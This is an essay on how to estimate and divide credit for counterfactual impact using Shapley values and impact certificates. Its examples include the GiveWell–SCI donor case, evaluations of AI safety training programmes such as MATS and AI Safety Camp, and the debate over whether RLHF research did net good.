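A harder case involved the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats intestinal parasites. A donor told GiveWell that they planned to give SCI $1 million. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million that year, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell counted the donor's million towards its target, it would recommend $1 million less from others, and SCI would receive $6.3 million. If the donor had kept the plan secret, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target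 halfway between these two totals, at $6.8 million, and the donor agreed.

This compromise made honesty less costly, but telling GiveWell still left SCI with $500,000 less than staying silent would have. A donor who cared only about SCI would therefore have said nothing. The arrangement depended on the donor also valuing good faith or GiveWell's advice.

Readers of the post suggested other solutions. David Barry tried weighting each side's preferred target by the amount of money it controlled, which gave $6.77 million. But under that rule, a donor who wanted SCI to have $25 million could raise the target by $4.35 million with a $1 million gift. Barry preferred to count only the total that the donor's gift could reach, $7.3 million, which lowered the compromise to $6.53 million. Michelle Hutchinson suggested that donors with similar values pool their information. One could fill the first charity's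 gap, and the other could fund the best alternative they found together.

In 2020, Sempere treated the dilemma as a game between GiveWell and the donor, with the maximums rounded to $6 million and $8 million. With two players, each gets the value of what they would have done alone plus half of what the two gain by cooperating. If the donor had no worthwhile alternative, the result is the same even split GiveWell chose.

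Sempere supports the split with certificates of impact, which let people buy and sell credit for good deeds. The donor gives the first dollar to SCI, and GiveWell and the donor each get half the credit. With the second dollar, the donor can give to SCI again or buy GiveWell's half of the credit for the first. Each further dollar to SCI does less good than the one before, so buying credit for the first dollar is the better choice. GiveWell passes the payment to GiveDirectly, which it prefers once SCI has reached its target. If they continue this way, half of the million goes to SCI and half to GiveDirectly.

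This result depends more on the certificates than on the Shapley value, since Sempere finds a very similar outcome if the parties trade counterfactual impacts instead. The even split also assumes that the credit from each dollar given sells for exactly one dollar, though the donor would have been willing to pay more and GiveWell to accept less.

If the donor had a good alternative, an even split would give the donor too little credit. Suppose giving the million to SCI is worth 1 unit, and without GiveWell's research the donor would have found another project worth 0.4. Cooperating then gains 0.6. Splitting that gain evenly makes the donor's fair share 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and GiveWell's 0.3. GiveWell would have to know what the donor would have done without its research, and the donor would have a reason to exaggerate the value of that alternative.

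## How AI safety organisations estimate the difference they make

GiveWell could not be sure what a donor would have done without its research. Similarly, AI safety organisations that train people or help them find jobs can't be sure what careers those people would otherwise have had. They can count how many of the people they helped now work in the field, but some would have entered it anyway.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviewed what 17 programmes had published about their results. None had compared its participants with similar people who did not take part. Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual relied on participants' self-reports. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome.

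### What the evaluations asked

The newest figures come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 new researchers in each cohort with experienced mentors. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Asked how the programme had helped, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé and 24 professional connections. The published results don't include an estimate of how many alumni would have entered the field without the programme. MATS treats the results as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. Some of the figures also look doubtful. In one cohort, 94 per cent of the 18 respondents are reported as working at AI safety organisations and all 18 at frontier labs, which is possible only if the two categories overlap.

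In an earlier survey, in 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes directly about the counterfactual, and 72 of them (46 per cent) responded. Of these, 78 per cent said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The combined figure does not show how many gave each answer. If "possibly" means a 20 per cent chance and "probably" means 80 per cent, the expected share of publications that depended on MATS could be anywhere from 16 to 62 per cent. MATS gave no cost per result.

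The same survey found that 30 per cent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks such motivated people are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety sooner, whether or not they would have entered it eventually. Ten per cent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent by one to six months.

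80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and now focuses on AI, also sends employers lists of possible candidates. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reports 491 searches and 24 known placements in which a search made some difference. It thinks 15 of the roles filled in 2025 would probably have stayed empty without its searches. Its evidence is that the employers weren't considering these candidates, who hadn't applied by another route. That shows the searches led employers to the candidates, but the employers might still have hired other people.

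The review gives no cost per placement. The whole organisation spent about $10.4 million in 2024, mostly on other things. A search used to take two to five hours, so at that rate each known placement would have taken 41 to 102 hours of staff time. Automation has since cut some searches to five minutes.

*Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?* (2016) divided about £700,000 of spending by some 1,500 career changes, weighted by their estimated importance, to get £470 each. A later version of the measure took hundreds of hours to compile, and different staff often gave the same career different scores. In 2022, 80,000 Hours counted 266 people who had changed job or course and who put the chance that they would not have done so without the organisation at 30 per cent or more. If the chance were exactly 30 per cent for each person, the organisation would be expected to have caused about 80 of the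 changes.

The most detailed evaluation is of AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which newcomers work on research projects in teams. Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research published it in January 2024. They traced the careers of 101 participants and found 21 who had no AI publications before the camp but had at least one afterwards, not counting work on their camp project. After excluding those who already had relevant research experience, they counted eight people, or 7.9 per cent of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

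They also surveyed participants from every camp. Of the 24 who replied, four said the camp had been pivotal. That is 16.7 per cent of respondents, or 1.6 per cent of all 249 participants if the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply. Holton and Yagudin estimated, with 70 per cent confidence, that the camp was pivotal for 5 to 10 per cent of participants. The table shows the resulting cost per new researcher for a year with 100 participants, and the cost at 1.6 per cent for comparison.

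| Participants who become researchers because of the camp | Yearly budget of $60,000 | Yearly budget of $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,500 | $187,500 |

AI Safety Camp's funding appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, quoted the same range as the evaluation's summary, $12,000 to $30,000. The organisers had paid Arb $10,000 for the evaluation, and two of Arb's directors were former participants. Holton and Yagudin disclosed these ties, and Holton had expected to find that almost everyone was already heading for AI safety. A bigger weakness is that the estimate is based on only eight people. Chance alone would allow a true rate of roughly 4 to 15 per cent, and this range doesn't account for doubt about whether the camp caused the eight changes.

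An organisation's estimated cost per new AI safety worker can change several times over depending on whether it counts people who were already heading into the field. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offered places to 342 people in 2022, at a cost of about £440 each, according to its *2022 AI alignment course impact*. A summary, *2022 AI alignment course*, reports that 105 more participants were later working on AI safety. It attributes 20 of these moves to the course and describes the other 85 as accelerated by the course. The total cost of about £150,000 comes to about £1,400 per new worker if all 105 count, or £7,500 if only the 20 do. Interest in AI was also growing quickly at the time, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown an increase even if the course had no effect.

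Funders have tried asking people what influenced their careers, instead of starting with the programmes. Coefficient Giving's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes surveys in 2020 and 2023 that put this question to a few hundred people. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, more than 60 per cent named a specific field-building project among the most important factors.

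In 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed 242 people and received 217 replies, an unusually high response rate. It weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each person's career to be, because helping one exceptional researcher might matter more than helping several average ones. But it had invited people mainly because their careers looked promising. Such a survey can't show how many others used the same projects and never entered the field, or how many people would have entered it without those projects.

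### Comparing people just above and below the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap way to get better evidence. Most programmes score their applicants and reject the majority. Evaluators could compare applicants who just missed a place with those who just got one by looking up who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Because much of this information is public, they would not need another survey, though they would need consent or another legal basis for using old applications.

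This relies on the two groups being about equally promising, and there is some evidence that they are. A senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers twice, and their scores typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale between the two ratings. The senior researcher had initially rated one of the two strongest performers below average.

Small samples are also a problem. Suppose half of the near misses end up in AI safety and the programme raises this to 60 per cent for participants. A comparison of 60 participants with 60 near misses would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference, whereas a comparison with 600 in each group would almost certainly detect it. Several programmes would therefore have to combine their data, and a single programme that found no difference shouldn't conclude that it had no effect.

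A more basic objection is that the people near the cutoff may not be the ones who contribute most. Someone who had rated hundreds of applicants for the training programme ML4Good estimated that the best three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither side has data on this. A funder could still use the comparison to decide whether to pay for ten more places, a more common decision than whether to close the programme.

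Kidd rejected a different suggestion, to choose randomly among good applicants, because it could waste the time of mentors who volunteer and want to pick their own fellows. That objection doesn't apply to looking up people MATS has already turned away.

### Seven applicants for one job

Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place could show that a programme helped someone get a job, but even a perfect comparison could not show whether the employer would otherwise have hired somebody just as good. If half of the people a programme placed would not have got their jobs without it, and a fifth of those jobs would otherwise have gone unfilled, only a tenth of its placements added a researcher to the field.

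The earlier example from Sempere of a single vacancy worth 100 units has a general solution. Suppose n equally good applicants would otherwise be idle, and the employer and the applicants can join in any order. The employer completes the value unless it comes first, which happens in one order out of n + 1. A particular applicant adds something only if the employer comes first and that applicant comes second. The Shapley values are therefore

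employer: 100n / (n + 1)

each applicant: 100 / (n(n + 1))

With seven applicants, the employer gets 87.5 and each applicant about 1.8. Sempere prints 85.71 and 2.38, the figures for six applicants. The employer's counterfactual impact is 100, and each applicant's is 0 because any of the others could have done the job.

Suppose a training programme produces an eighth applicant. The total remains 100, so the programme has added nothing. But the employer's Shapley value rises to 88.9, and the new applicant gets 1.4, which the programme could claim as a benefit. A programme should therefore not use its graduates' Shapley values to decide whether to train more of them.

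Real applicants differ in ability and would do useful work elsewhere if they weren't hired. Suppose the best applicant would do 100 units of good in the post and 40 elsewhere, while the second best would do 90 in the post and 30 elsewhere. If the best gets the post, the total is 100 + 30 = 130. If the second best gets it, the total is 90 + 40 = 130. Hiring the best applicant gains the employer 10 units but leaves the total unchanged, because another organisation gets 10 units less.

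An additional applicant is worth much more if the post would otherwise have stayed empty, which depends on what the field lacks. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, along with a view that the real shortage is of senior mentors, managers and grantmakers. If so, another junior researcher may mostly displace someone else. Programmes could still save employers time by screening candidates, but that is a smaller benefit than adding a researcher. Programmes would have to ask employers to measure it.

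### One career claimed four times

Every organisation that helped a researcher can include that researcher's career in its results. One AI Safety Camp participant described going from the camp to a research community and an introductory course, then to MATS twice, and then to a grant for independent research. The same happens with new organisations. In the 2024 MATS survey, a respondent said Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, and AI Safety Camp's organisers count two of Apollo's founders and four of its staff among their successes.

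Suppose a career worth 100 units depended on an adviser, a training programme, a funder and an employer. If all four were necessary, each has a counterfactual impact of 100, and their reports add up to 400. The Shapley value gives each 25. (Counting the researcher, who did the work, as a fifth necessary party would reduce this to 20.)

The table shows how the shares change if another funder could have stepped in. The adviser, programme and employer remain necessary.

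| Situation | Adviser, programme and employer (each) | Funder | Other funder | Funder's counterfactual impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would have paid | 25 | 25 | – | 100 |
| Another funder certainly would have, as a background fact | 33.3 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Another funder certainly would have, and counts as a player | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 60% chance that another funder would have, as a background fact | 30 | 10 | – | 40 |

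When the funder is easy to replace, everyone else's share of the credit rises, even though they did nothing more. An adviser that wanted a larger share would therefore have a reason to argue that the funder was easy to replace.

Some organisations limit how much credit they claim. Impact Academy, which runs fellowships, gives an example in which it rates a fellow's expected contribution at 2 before the programme and 10 afterwards. It estimates that it caused 10 per cent of the increase, so it claims 0.8. Staff at 80,000 Hours wrote in a 2018 comment that the organisation rarely claimed more than 30 per cent of the value of a career change, and usually assumed that it had brought the change forward by six months to four years.

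Claiming less reduces double counting but does not eliminate it. Suppose a researcher would have started two years later without the adviser, one year later without the training programme, and two and a half years later without either. If the adviser claims two years and the programme claims one, their claims add up to three years, half a year more than they saved together. The Shapley value averages what each would have saved alone with what each added to the other. The adviser would have saved a year and a half alone and added two years to the programme, so it gets 1.75 years. The programme would have saved half a year alone and added one year to the adviser, so it gets 0.75 years. These shares add up to two and a half years.

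Kidd thinks it is often hard to assign Shapley values to the stages of a career. He would judge each programme by how well it does its own job, and give more money to whichever stage is the bottleneck. An organiser of AI Safety Camp objected that people don't move through stages in order, citing someone who led a project at the camp one year and joined another as a participant the next. Kidd's suggestion still seems right for a funder's next grant. If 50 trained people are waiting for ten mentors, another mentor is worth more than another introductory course, however the funder divides the credit for past successes.

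### Research that may have helped and harmed

All these shares depend on the career having been good for the world, an assumption that Holton and Yagudin list explicitly. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey would probably not have gone into technical research without the programme, but put the chance that the change was for the better below 70 per cent. A count of careers that the programme changed would still include this person as a success.

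The best-known dispute of this kind concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model learns to give answers that the second rates highly. Researchers interested in safety did much of the early work on it, as a step towards AI systems that do what people want. RLHF later helped companies turn language models into popular chatbots.

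Paul Christiano, who led much of that early work at OpenAI, defended it in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that safety researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study harder problems, such as supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't judge. He thought the commercial effect had been small, because companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and because the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would develop it.

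Critics, including Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought RLHF had mattered much more than Christiano believed to products such as ChatGPT, whose success drew huge investment into AI. They thought that without it, chatbots would have been clumsier and less money would have gone into making AI more powerful. Christiano expected that companies would still have sold nearly the same products, but that safety researchers would have started work on the harder problems later.

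The two sides could agree about everything RLHF did and still disagree about whether it was good, because they differ on how much of the same commercial advantage imitation would have given companies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the research did 30 units of good by giving safety researchers an early start, and that a world without any such method would have avoided 40 units of harm from faster AI development. If imitation would have given companies 90 per cent of the advantage, the research caused only 4 units of the harm, and its net effect is +26. If imitation would have given them 20 per cent, the research caused 32 units, and its net effect is −2.

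Christiano's argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway also reduces the benefit he can claim, since safety researchers would eventually have had the method too. His case therefore depends on the early start having helped safety researchers more than it helped companies. This is plausible for the years when language models were too weak to sell.

Dividing the harm among several parties can even change the sign of the researchers' estimated impact. In the critics' version, suppose the 32 units of harm also required a company to sell the chatbot and investors to pay for larger models, while the 30 units of good required only the RLHF researchers and the safety researchers who built on their work. Because Shapley values are additive, the RLHF researchers' value is half of the good minus a third of the harm, or 15 − 10.7 = +4.3. But without their work, the world would have been 2 units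 better off. Someone deciding whether to do the research should use this second figure, since the Shapley value is positive only because it assigns most of the harm to other people.

Kidd cited the RLHF dispute as a reason evaluators of AI safety programmes need technical expertise. Evaluators without that expertise could at least report possible benefits and harms separately. An organisation that did 30 units of good and 30 of harm has the same net figure as one that did nothing, but a funder would want to be able to tell them apart.

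### AI without its early safety advocates

The baseline is even harder to judge for people who influenced a whole field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom warned about superintelligent AI long before most AI researchers took the idea seriously. A participant in one online debate guessed that without them or direct replacements, AI in 2025 would have been much the same but six months to a year behind, with less attention to safety. Science fiction, chess computers and rapid growth in computing power had already interested many technical people in thinking machines. Yudkowsky also introduced founders to funders, but others might have made similar introductions a little later.

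Another participant thought this treated technology as inevitable. Solar and nuclear power each went through decades of neglect, and if Microsoft and Facebook had led AI development, they might not have concentrated on language models. Companies whose founders worried about safety have also behaved differently from others, which suggests that early influences last.

Both accounts imply that the advocates sped up AI and also drew attention to its risks, so their contribution is mixed in the same way as RLHF's. The first account also excludes people who would have directly replaced them. If someone else would have given the same warnings two years later, Yudkowsky and Bostrom's counterfactual impact would mainly be that the warnings came two years earlier. There is only one history to study, with no comparison group, so a precise estimate of their impact would deserve little trust.

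### Paying for results or for the difference made

Funders who reward finished work have to decide whether it matters that the work would have happened anyway. This came up with the AI Alignment Prize, a contest begun in 2017 for research on making AI do what people intend. One award went to a 67-page paper that was already in progress. A critic saw no point in that award if the prize was meant to encourage work that would not otherwise happen.

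The critic's argument is strongest when money is scarce. Suppose ten papers win $5,000 each, but the prize prompted only two of them. The funder pays $25,000 for each additional paper, and could have got them for $5,000 each by paying only those two authors.

But the funder would have to know which two they were. One of the prize's funders replied that if the prize required additional work, every author would have to make it look as though the prize might have made a difference, and nobody could check. The funder's larger aim was for people who do good alignment research to be consistently paid for it. Others pointed out that a prize also confers prestige, which depends on people trusting that the judges chose the most useful work.

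A rule that paid only for additional work would also reward the wrong people, because it would give the prize to someone who threatened to quit and nothing to someone committed enough to do the research unpaid. At MATS, the rule would deny stipends to the 30 per cent of alumni who said they would have come without one, and the next cohort would learn to say they needed the money. For prizes, rewarding useful results therefore seems better, even though some of the money would go to work that would have happened anyway. A funder can check the prize's effect separately by tracking whether more people enter the field after it begins.

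Impact certificates, the tradable claims to credit that Sempere used in the case of GiveWell and its donor, also reward results, but their sellers must first agree who owns how much of the credit. *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, for example, values a report on $100,000 of donations and says that the funders, the grantee and possibly the researchers whom the grantee hired must share the credit to avoid double counting.

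One proposal has a rule for crediting people who improve someone else's project. If Bea raises the value of Ann's project from 100 to 105, Bea gets 5/105 of the certificate, or 4.8 per cent, and Ann gets no credit for making the improvement possible. The Shapley value would give Bea half that share, because the extra 5 units depended on Ann's project as well as Bea's improvement.

Agreeing on the shares also takes time. A participant in the same discussion estimated that each of the other contributors would spend half an hour on a call and five minutes arranging it. For a workshop with ten contributors, that is more than five hours of other people's time, which could easily be worth more than the certificate. A default rule, such as equal shares unless someone objects, would be less accurate but much quicker.
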